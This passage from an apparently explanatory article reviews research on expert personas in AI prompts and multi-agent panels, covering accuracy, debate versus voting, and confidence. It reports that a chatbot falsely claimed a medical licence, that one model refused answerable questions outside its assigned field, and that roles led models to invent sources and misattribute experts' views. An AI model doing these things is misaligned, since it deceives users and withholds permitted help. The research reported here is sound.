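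The reply works better for many persona panels than for Emilie. The user may have picked the roles, and someone who types "answer as a cardiologist" is unlikely to believe that a doctor is answering. The agents also usually lack an invented biography, so there is less to contradict the notice.

Critics can answer that advice is different from fiction. People don't watch a hospital drama to decide whether to take a drug, but a medical panel is useful only if people act on its answers. A company can't sensibly market a panel as a source of good advice and then tell users to treat everything in it as made up.

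A general disclaimer may also do little to counter a specific statement later in the conversation. Character.AI says that every chat carries a disclaimer, but when the investigator asked "Emilie" about a Pennsylvania licence, the chatbot claimed to have one and gave a number. For a disclaimer to be credible, the developer would also have to make sure that the agents admit they have no licence. Cooley recommends building limits into the model and the moderation system, and warns that a court might treat a disclaimer as evidence that the company knew the law.

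The wording of an AI notice matters as well. An earlier version of the New York bill required a notice at least as large as any other text on the site, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Even a notice that large would address only one of the critics' charges. A user who knows that the cardiologist, the neurologist and the pharmacist are all AI can still count their agreement as three opinions. To prevent that, the site would also have to disclose in the notice that one model wrote all three. A notice also can't replace the consent of a real person whose name appears on the panel.

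Developers could also keep the expert title in the prompt and show the user a description of the task instead. The agent told to act as a cardiologist would appear as "possible heart problems", and MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger as "the case against the leading diagnosis". The model would receive the same prompt, and the user would still know what each paragraph was about. If a company objected that people would trust "possible heart problems" less than "cardiologist", it would be conceding the critics' main point, that the title itself makes people trust the output more.

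## Does an expert label make a model more accurate?

The word "cardiologist" is worth keeping in a hidden prompt only if it improves the model's answers. To test this, researchers give one model the same questions with and without a role, and with no discussion between personas. On exam questions with known answers, an expert label usually makes little difference and sometimes lowers the score. The label has a clearer effect on longer answers, where it changes the style and which points the model mentions.

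### The Wharton study

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all encouraged people to assign roles to their models. OpenAI's developer materials, for instance, suggest the prompt "You are a world-class Python developer." *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton business school, tested whether such prompts make models more accurate. It covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

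The models answered two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field answer about 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields get about 34%, even with full web access. The second set was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Models' scores were slightly lower in these subjects than in others, which left more room for a role to improve them.

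One of the twelve prompts had no persona, and eight called the model a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three gave it low-knowledge roles: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Even the no-persona version used a default system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

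Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, because its answers vary and a single run could make a useless prompt look good. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, this gave 4,950 answers per prompt from each model.

No expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt on GPQA Diamond with any model. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 percentage points. This gain has no obvious explanation, and Basil and colleagues attribute it to a quirk of that model.

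On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and the researchers found nine significant drops. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored modestly higher with all five expert personas tested on that benchmark, including 8.9 points higher with the engineering expert. But each expert answered the questions from all three fields, so a match between title and subject can't fully explain the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such benefit.

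Basil and colleagues also tested whether matching the expert to the question's subject improved accuracy. A physics question, for example, went to a physics expert, a maths expert and an economics expert. None of these experts did significantly better than the plain prompt on GPQA Diamond. When assigned a mismatched field, Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer, declining an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A panel could lose useful contributions if its economist declined to discuss a medical question that the same model could have answered without a role.

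The low-knowledge roles often reduced accuracy. The toddler role did so in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication. So the roles did affect the models' answers, but mostly by making them less accurate. Playing a physicist doesn't give a model any new knowledge, although a model playing a toddler can leave out things it knows.

An average effect near zero can also hide large changes on individual questions. Some prompts made a model much better at one question and much worse at another. Someone who tries a role once and gets a better answer may conclude that the role works, when it would have made answers worse just as often on other questions.

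### Earlier tests with 162 roles

Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, but "it matters less today". An earlier study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), suggests that personas never mattered much for factual questions. It tested 162 roles on nine open models, using 2,410 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to medicine. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend.

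None of the roles significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the same field as the question did slightly better than other roles.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether using a different role for each question would work better. Accuracy rose considerably when they chose the best role for each question after seeing the results, but with 162 roles, even random guesses among four options would almost certainly include the right answer at least once. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random. Panels that let a model pick the experts face the same problem, at least on factual questions.

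Roles do affect a model's answers, though, even if they don't make it more accurate on average. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared a different set of 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models they tested, answers varied more between personas than between rewordings.

### Narrow experts and irrelevant details

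*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the most favourable large study of expert labels, tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. The minimum requirement for an expert persona was that it shouldn't make the model worse. Personas met this requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, mostly because they made no significant difference.

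A few models did better than that, including Llama-3.1-70B, which improved significantly on 37% of tasks with personas expert in a specific branch of a subject and got significantly worse on none. With very narrow expert personas, Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Across all models, accuracy rose significantly on average with the specific and very narrow personas, but not with broad ones such as "an expert in history".

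Part of the narrow experts' advantage may come from how the researchers created them. Another model read each question and suggested a suitable specialist, such as an expert in Minoan civilization. That label includes the question's topic, which may work as a hint to the answering model. The Wharton experts were labeled with whole fields, which gave no such hint. The difference also fits Solo Performance Prompting's finding that personas chosen for the task do better than a fixed set.

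Persona details that are irrelevant to a task can still change a model's performance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Larissa, or one of six favourite colours. For each task, they compared the lowest score in each group with the score for no persona. The scores differed significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the persona score was usually lower. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

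Using the lowest score exaggerates the effect of a typical name, since the worst of twelve results will often be low by chance. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average in a separate analysis. A developer who gives the lawyer agent a name and hobbies to make it more lifelike could therefore make its answers less accurate. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details reduced the problem only in the largest ones, with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

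### PRISM and the difference between knowledge and style

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. A model acquires most of its knowledge in its first stage of training, by predicting huge amounts of text. In a later stage, it learns to follow instructions, use a suitable tone and refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues argue that a persona strengthens what the model learned in the later stage but can interfere with its recall of facts.

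A paper published in March 2026 tested six open models, all small and at least a year old by then. On the full MMLU test, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona. It fell to 68.0% with a short label such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the short label meant about 500 fewer correct answers.

The results were different for written answers, which another model scored from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the scores for writing, roleplay, reasoning, science (by 0.60 points) and extracting information from a text (by 0.65). Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for maths. Each category had only ten questions, so one or two answers could account for much of a change.

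One of the better results was an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, the model wrote two plain sentences. When given the persona of a professional writer, it added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points for comment. The second email required no more knowledge than the first, but it scored 9 rather than 7.

A "safety monitor" persona also made models refuse more harmful requests. On a set of 79 attempts to trick a model into harmful behaviour, refusals rose from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). The test contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the model also refused more of those.

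The paper's example of lost accuracy is a question about the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Two dice can land in 36 ways, and only a pair of ones gives a total below 3, so the answer is 35/36. Mistral-7B got this right without a persona and scored 9. With a maths persona, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3, and scored 1.5. The longer versions of that persona included an instruction to double-check calculations. The example is not typical, since the average score for maths fell by only a tenth of a point.

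#### How much of the drop is lost knowledge?

The MMLU result is weaker evidence against expert labels than it appears. Hu and colleagues measured how likely each model was to continue with A, B, C or D and took the most likely letter as its choice, rather than letting it write out an answer. A persona could make a model more likely to start with an explanation, which could disturb those probabilities without reducing the model's knowledge.

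One of their results is hard to explain any other way. On social science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost some of its knowledge should still do about as well as chance.

Hu and colleagues had no social scientist among their twelve personas, so for social science questions they used a description of a helpful assistant instead of an expert. They did the same for a mixed group of other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B, which appears to be the source of the headline figures, lost accuracy in those two groups. In science and the humanities, where the persona was a matching expert, the paper's full results list identical scores for the model with and without the persona. This conflicts with the paper's text, which describes losses in all four groups.

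The experiments therefore show that extra text in the prompt can disturb a small model, but they do not clearly show that a claim of expertise does. Results for two reasoning models also suggest that the particular role matters little, since personas from any field tended to improve the models' scores for reasoning, coding and science.

PRISM is designed to keep the gains from personas without the losses. A model answers practice questions with and without a persona and compares the two answers. It then trains itself on the persona answers it rated higher, and learns when to apply that training. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM left accuracy on MMLU unchanged at 71.7% and raised the average over all the tests from 71.8 to 73.5.

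### Newer models

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, September 2026) tested roles on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model than those in the Wharton study. The model answered 4,488 science questions from nine tasks under five system prompts, and was allowed to write out its reasoning. The shortest role was one sentence, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician." The longest were manuals for a profession, typically about 2,500 words, with advice on methods, tools and common mistakes.

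| System prompt | Average accuracy over the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 72.7% |
| One-sentence role that matches the question | 72.5% |
| General guide to scientific rigour, with no profession's methods | 73.0% |
| Full manual for a matching profession | 72.1% |
| Full manual for an unrelated profession | 72.4% |

These differences are too small to favour any of the prompts. A manual for the wrong profession did as well as one for the right one, so the detailed advice apparently did not improve accuracy on these questions. Answers with a manual cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as those with the plain prompt, whereas the one-sentence role added little cost. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that created the manuals, so he had reason to hope for a better result.

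On 60 harder problems that required analysing biological data with software tools, the model did worse with the bioinformatician manual, solving 46.7% of them compared with 56.7% without it. Much of that gap came from limits on tokens and time. The program resent the manual at every step, so the model more often ran out of tokens before finishing.

In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) got a similar result after giving Claude Sonnet 5 a one-line role as a particular expert, such as the AI researcher Richard Sutton. The model found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in four engineering tasks, with or without a role. It evidently didn't need the role for these tasks, but they were too easy to show much improvement.

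The role also made the model more willing to answer when it didn't know. Kassis asked 20 questions about obscure positions that the experts had taken in public. The plain model never attributed a wrong position to an expert, but with the one-line role it did so one to three times, depending on which AI model graded the answers. The sample is small, but guessing at a real person's views is a particular problem for products like Grammarly's Expert Review.

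### More depth, less clarity

The effect of a label is clearer on open-ended questions. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 such questions from medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and another model scored them out of 5. With a simple label such as "You are an expert economist", the average score for accuracy stayed at 4.05, while depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72.

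Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. For requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the label raised the average score by about 0.01 points, which is practically nothing. More detailed roles did somewhat better on advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where they made the answers more cautious. For requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the label lowered the score by about 0.1 points, so a student who wants to understand inflation is probably better off without the economist label.

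Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found larger effects in requests based on real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They tested eight models on each request with and without the role. A model scored the answers against a checklist, and its depth ratings mostly matched those of human reviewers in a sample of cases. The role raised the expert-depth score by 10.5 points out of 100 on Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 on GPT-5.4, but made no difference on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

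The same roles made every model worse at following exact instructions. The researchers had added requirements that a program could check, such as a fixed number of sentences or a ban on commas. The share of answers that met all the requirements fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. This could cause trouble in a panel, where the program that counts the votes may require each agent to return only a single number.

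Roles also led to more unsupported details, mainly because the answers became longer. Ji and colleagues examined 321 such details that one large model produced in its expert roles. About a third were statistics without a source, and a quarter were names of people, organisations or other specific things. These details can look like expertise to a reader.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

Multiple-choice exams are a poor way to test whether an expert role prompts a model to raise relevant issues, because the answer options already include them. If an exam about the São Paulo offer listed the early dismissal clause as an option, a model would only have to recognise it, whereas a model advising the actual user has to bring it up unprompted.

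In an example from Ji and colleagues, a user asked for computer code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model gave a general method for predicting sepsis. With the words "as a data scientist" added, its answer also included an unprompted warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can cause dangerous brain swelling in patients with a brain injury. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

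An accuracy test with a fixed list of answers could easily have missed that difference. But this is one case, which the researchers picked to illustrate their point. The assigned role was data scientist, which isn't a medical role and doesn't explain why the model mentioned brain swelling. The model may just have written a more thorough answer, which a request for more detail could also have produced.

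The same doubt applies to the São Paulo panel. An assistant without a lawyer persona might well mention early dismissal if the user asked, "What could go wrong that I haven't asked about?" None of these studies compared an expert label with a direct request like this. A useful test would count the real risks and false alarms that each prompt produces.

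## Do different roles in discussion beat independent answers at equal cost?

An expert label does little to improve a single model's exam score, but roles could still help a panel if they led its members to make different mistakes and discussion let them correct one another. Testing this requires comparing a discussion with roles, a discussion without roles and a vote among independent answers, all at similar cost, which few studies have done. Motger and colleagues found that debate studies usually assign personas by hand and rarely test whether differences between the personas improve the result.

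### Fifty strange personas on 23 models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the most direct test. It used 23 open models from eleven families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The models answered 100 questions each in arithmetic, school maths, multiple-choice academic subjects and commonsense, and wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists.

In the basic debate, three copies of one model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own twice, for nine answers in all. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The persona debate was the same as the basic one, except that each copy had a different persona. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 models.

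| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 81.9% |

Debate beat a single agent by four points, but it didn't beat the vote. The only significant difference between debate and the vote was on commonsense questions, where the vote did better. Adding personas eliminated more than half of debate's gain.

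The comparison gave debate an advantage because it matched the number of answers, not the total computation. With the extra reading, the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the votes and took 1.6 times as long.

Some of the gain over a single agent may have little to do with reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models, got 17% of the academic questions right on its own, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It probably often failed to give an answer that the program could read, which counted as an error. With three agents or nine attempts, at least one is likely to give a readable answer, and the model's score rose to 49% with debate and 45% with voting.

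Discussion did correct mistakes. Agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one about twice as often as the reverse. In a separate test of ten teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and stayed about level through five rounds. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that discussion takes a lot of computation to get an improvement that voting also provides, not that it is harmful.

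They also found two technical errors that could have reversed their conclusions. Some debates exceeded the models' input limits, so agents returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and the gap disappeared when they raised the limit. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, a cap on reasoning length cut off many of the independent answers, which made debate look 3.2 points better. Without the cap, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%. Earlier studies that didn't check for such errors may have mistaken their effects for those of discussion.

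### Near-identical personas did worst

Ferreira and colleagues had expected varied personas to help. When the personas didn't help, the researchers tested whether the problem was the variety or the personas themselves.

They wrote 50 personas and measured how similarly each model represented them internally. For three personas whose pairwise similarities are *a*, *b* and *c*, the diversity score is

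*D* = 1 + 2*abc* − *a*² − *b*² − *c*²

The score is 0 for three identical personas and 1 for three unrelated ones. It is about 0.03 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.5 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5. Fifty personas can form 19,600 different teams of three. For each model, the researchers ranked all these teams and tested eleven, from the most alike to the most different.

| Task | Most alike, compared with no personas | Most different, compared with no personas |
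|---|---|---|
| School maths | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Academic questions | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Commonsense questions | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |

Ferreira and colleagues call this a persona tax. They argue that playing any character uses up capacity that a small model needs for the question, and that varying the characters only reduces the loss. The tax was lower for stronger models, as we would expect if they are right. The length of the persona descriptions explained little of the tax.

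The personas themselves may more simply explain at least part of the loss. One was a sceptic "whose sole purpose is to argue the inverse of the majority opinion", another was a Zen master who communicates only in riddles, and a third was an infant who couldn't yet speak. A model that plays these roles faithfully will sometimes give a bad answer, however much capacity it has.

The ranking also doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because each step changes which personas are on the team. Individual personas differed in their effect on accuracy by up to 21 points, so the most similar teams may have done worst because they contained especially harmful personas. Giving all three agents the same persona, and testing each of the 50 personas this way, would separate the two effects.

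Teams with more varied personas did not disagree more in their first answers, even though the models represented the personas as different. This result is worse news for persona panels, and it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that varied personas did less damage because they spread the errors out.

The study's relevance to expert panels is limited. Most of the models were small, and the personas were mostly unusual ways of thinking, not professions suited to the question. A few had jobs, such as a forensic pathologist and an industrial safety inspector, but they answered school maths and commonsense questions. The researchers also wrote 50 ordinary personas, such as a "meticulous analyst", but used them only for early calibration. When Choi and colleagues gave agents suitable professions, voting on medical questions improved slightly.

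Larger models may also handle roles better. Llama 4 Scout, the largest in the study, scored 87% on academic questions with varied personas and 83% with a vote of nine. On commonsense questions, it scored 91% with personas and 89% with the vote. Each set had only 100 questions, so the personas led by only four questions in the first set and two in the second.

### Different models instead of different personas

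Ferreira and colleagues also formed 80 teams of three different models, without personas. These teams averaged 88.4% when they debated, while a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. The strength of the members mattered far more than whether they debated or voted, since teams of three strong models averaged 93.7% and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%.

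Mixing models did help. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by ten points or more. But voting helped more than debate in those cases, beating the best member by an average of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate. Teams of three strong models were an exception, as debate beat voting by a small but significant 0.4 points.

The study therefore suggests that model diversity helps more than persona diversity, though it did not compare the two directly. A developer who can run three different models would probably do better to have them vote than to give one model three personas.

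Even then, combining models that make different errors doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. In a small experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by vote. The two models' errors overlapped less than those of repeated answers from one model, but the mixed vote was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate, a difference well within the noise.

Discussion may be more useful for creative work, where there is no correct answer to vote for. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested panels of five models from different families. Debate scored higher for quality than voting, with 85.6 against 79.2 on one set of tasks and 84.1 against 78.8 on another. It also made the results of separate sessions more alike, even though the models were different. A modified debate method restored the variety with little or no loss of quality. Ordinary debate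 might therefore suit someone who wants one polished story better than someone who wants many different ideas.

### PACE's audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used PACE to re-examine nine studies covering 516 multi-agent setups and check how often their published gains over a single answer held up under a fairer comparison.

Five of the studies tested the same systems against both a single answer and a vote among repeated answers, which gave 318 comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of them. In 53 of those 123, it did not beat the vote.

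That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 15 of the 53 advantages had been larger than chance variation could explain. The 70 remaining advantages aren't necessarily evidence for discussion either, since many of the votes used less computation than the systems they were compared with.

Across the eight studies that used repeated answers or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than the simpler method and failed to beat it in 74% of comparisons. Where researchers had matched the budget, the multi-agent systems were only slightly worse, by an average of 1.2 points.

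Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns against reading these figures as averages for the whole field. Six of the nine studies were sceptical checks of claims about multi-agent systems, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 setups. The audit breaks its results down by system layout, subject and model size, but not by whether the agents had personas, so it offers only indirect evidence about expert roles. It still gives strong reason to check what a panel was compared with.

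One exception in the audited studies was a system that human specialists designed for a particular task. It got 96.5% right, compared with 57.0% for a vote among five answers and at most 63.0% for automatically designed agent teams. It also had specialised tools, so its success is better evidence for the value of good engineering than for the value of discussion.

#### A test on the same questions

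Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, without personas, on 250 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. After three rounds, the debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debate used about 40% more tokens.

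Stopping the debate after the first answers and taking a vote would have saved 78% of its tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Developers can make the same comparison on their own panels without generating new answers, because the first answers are already in the records.

### When agents have different evidence

In both experiments, every agent had the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents that held different evidence. The puzzle was based on the hidden profile, a design psychologists use to study how human groups share information.

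Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates, each scored on ten criteria. All the agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. The other six favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. The wrong candidate led by six points on any one agent's information, but the right candidate won 38 to 32 on all ten criteria.

Independent voting should fail here because each agent's own information favors the wrong candidate, but discussion should succeed if the agents share their information. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 200 such puzzles.

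| Method | Right answers | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among the five agents | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Debate among the five agents | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated puzzles | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guess | 25% | none |
| One agent with all ten criteria | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting, including a vote among 30 answers that used almost as many tokens and was right only 1% of the time. But debate was still less accurate than guessing, and no more accurate than a fake debate in which the agents received messages about other puzzles, so the content of the discussion doesn't seem to have helped.

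The agents often left out part of their evidence. Their first messages mentioned 63% of the private criteria, but every agent mentioned both of its own in only 12 of the 200 puzzles. Even in those 12, the debate was right only a third of the time. When all five agents backed the same wrong candidate, an agent switched to another candidate only about 4% of the time.

This result came from one small model on an artificial puzzle, but other models have the same problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites HiddenBench, a similar test by Li and colleagues, in which groups of agents across 15 models averaged 30.1% and single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. For the job in São Paulo, the safest design would be to give one agent the contract, the budget and the job description together. Splitting them among a panel makes sense only if they are too long for one input or privacy rules keep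 them apart. Even then, the program should require each agent to report its evidence before giving an opinion.

### The case for mixture-of-agents

The ninth study in PACE's audit, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026), reached the opposite conclusion from the other eight. It found that well-tuned multi-agent methods beat voting when using comparable compute. The best method was mixture-of-agents, which combines drafts in several layers instead of having agents converse.

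Their best setup has four layers. In the first, five copies of a model each answer the question independently. In the second, five copies each read all five answers and write an improved one. The third layer repeats this with the second layer's answers. In the fourth, a single copy merges the latest five into a final answer, for a total of 16 model runs. The merging instructions include a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong.

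Each layer receives only the previous layer's answers, so the input doesn't keep growing as it did in the study's debates, where agents kept the earlier exchanges.

Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 setups of four methods. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with budgets of up to about 20 times the cost of a single answer.

| Method | Best setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
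| One answer | One run | 64.3% |
| Vote among independent answers | Ten answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | Four agents, two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five copies, four layers | 71.4% |

Mixture-of-agents worked best when the number of copies was one more than the number of layers. In debate, adding agents helped more than adding rounds, up to four agents. When the budget allowed no more than three single answers, voting worked best. Extra computation helped much more on medium and hard questions than on easy ones.

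These results support reading and merging several answers, but not assigning different roles, because every agent received the same instruction calling it a "reasoning expert".

#### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure computing use. PACE counts all tokens equally, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. A model can read its input tokens in parallel but must write its answer one token at a time. Their formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one on the hardware they assumed. A three-agent debate that uses as many tokens as 18.6 plain answers would then take about as long as ten plain answers.

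Both measures are useful. Running time matters to a company with its own computers, whereas someone who pays a provider should use the provider's prices. A panel could beat voting at equal running time but lose to it at equal price, or the reverse.

The cost measure can't explain everything, however. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested mixture-of-agents, using Llama 3.1 8B and 11 runs per question, and it scored 50.8% on MMLU-Pro. A simple vote among the five answers in its first layer would have scored about 56%, so merging the answers reduced accuracy regardless of cost. A 70-billion-parameter model may be better at recognising the right answer among several, which would also fit the small advantage that debate gave Ferreira and colleagues' strongest teams. PACE's version also didn't follow the rule for the number of layers, so its poor result may partly reflect bad tuning.

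Chance may have contributed too. Each accuracy figure from Wunderlich and colleagues has a margin of error of about three points either way, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could easily be noise. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is more convincing, especially because the method also did well on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

But the researchers chose the best setups on the same 1,000 questions they used to report scores, which favours methods with more settings to adjust. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated the general problem with 20 systems that were no better than their rival. Picking the top scorer on 100 questions and judging it by that same score produced a false win 24.6% of the time. Testing the chosen system on new questions cut this to 2.0%. A fair test of mixture-of-agents would fix the setup before running it on questions not used for tuning.

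### Which model should play which role?

A developer who builds a panel from several models also has to decide where to put the strong ones. Hou, Fang and Wang (2026) studied this in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, using a system that predicts from medical records whether a patient will die in hospital.

One analyst agent compares the patient with a similar past patient who died, and a second compares the patient with one who survived. Neither analyst is told its past patient's outcome. A third agent, the integrator, reads both comparisons, can use retrieved medical information, and estimates the patient's risk of death. The system flags the patient if the estimate is above 50%.

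Despite the study's title, the two analysts have identical instructions and differ only in the past patient they receive. Hou and colleagues kept each role's instructions almost unchanged and varied whether the large gpt-oss-120B or the small Qwen2.5-7B filled the role.

In a test on 100 patients, replacing only the large integrator with the small one raised the share of deaths that the system flagged from 13.0% to 64.8%, but it also raised the number of survivors flagged by mistake from 9 to 23 out of 46. The main difference was that the small model classified more patients as high-risk.

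Hou and colleagues conclude that the integrator's model sets the threshold for a warning. But in their table, the share of deaths flagged fell to 18.5% when the small model handled retrieval as well as integration, so the integrator's effect also depends on what it receives from the other parts of the system.

To separate good judgement from a low threshold for predicting death, the researchers measured how often each system estimated a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These figures come from nearly 1,000 patients.

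| System | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| One large model with only the patient's record | 0.763 |
| Large models in every role | 0.730 |
| Large analysts and a small integrator | 0.706 |
| One large model with the record, both past patients and retrieved information | 0.638 |

Dividing the extra material among several agents worked better than giving it all to one. But the large model did best alone and without that material, and this took only one run. A hospital that wants more warnings could lower that model's threshold from 50% at no extra cost.

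## Does agreement among personas show that an answer is right?

The members of a panel may state high confidence in an answer, and they may agree with one another. Either is a useful sign that the answer is right only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In the studies below, some on panels with personas and some on identical agents, both signs are much weaker than they look.

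### An expert role changes confidence more than accuracy

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether giving a model a role changes its estimate of how well it will do. They mainly tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level.

One prompt asked the model to answer ten questions. A separate prompt showed it the same ten and asked it to estimate, without answering them, how many it could get right. The researchers ran both prompts with no role, and then with the model in the role of an expert in the subject, a layman and a "randomly chosen person".

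The measure was how much more a model overestimated a role's score than its own. Suppose a model predicts six right answers with no role and nine in the expert role, but gets five both times. It overestimates its own score by one and the expert's by four, so the role adds three to the overestimate.

All three models overestimated their accuracy more when playing an expert than when answering as themselves, and less when playing a layman, though their actual accuracy was about the same in every role. A panel that weights votes by confidence could therefore give its cardiologist more say than its layperson, even if the same model plays both and is equally accurate in each role.

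The accuracy and confidence measurements used different prompts, which limits what this result shows. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model it was an expert. To measure confidence, they described a person called A, an expert in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer. A real physicist would get more physics questions right than a layman, so a higher estimate for A is sensible. The experiment shows that the models' estimates depend on the title and don't predict how the models will perform in the role. It doesn't quite show that an expert agent states more confidence during a discussion.

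Another of their tests comes closer, because it put the model in the role for both tasks. The roles specified race, gender and age instead of expertise. Llama and Claude were underconfident in every role, and more so as women than as men, although their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied less from role to role.

Models are also overconfident when they aren't given a role. When GPT-4o answered expert-level chemistry questions and estimated its score in the same reply, it estimated 69.4% but scored 38.9%. When it made the estimate separately, it estimated 51.1% and scored 37.8%. Across all nine combinations of subject and level, separate estimates cut GPT-4o's average calibration error from 23.2 points to 13.2. (The paper gives 33.2 and 13.8, apparently because its averages for GPT-4o and Claude are swapped.) A panel's developer could easily ask for confidence estimates separately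 too.

### What discussion does to confidence

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied debates among ten copies of the same small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B), without personas. Each copy gave an answer, a short explanation and a confidence from 0 to 100, then revised its answer twice after reading what the other nine had written.

The study also included two controls. In one, agents revised their answers twice without seeing other agents' answers. In the other, they read explanations of unrelated problems before revising.

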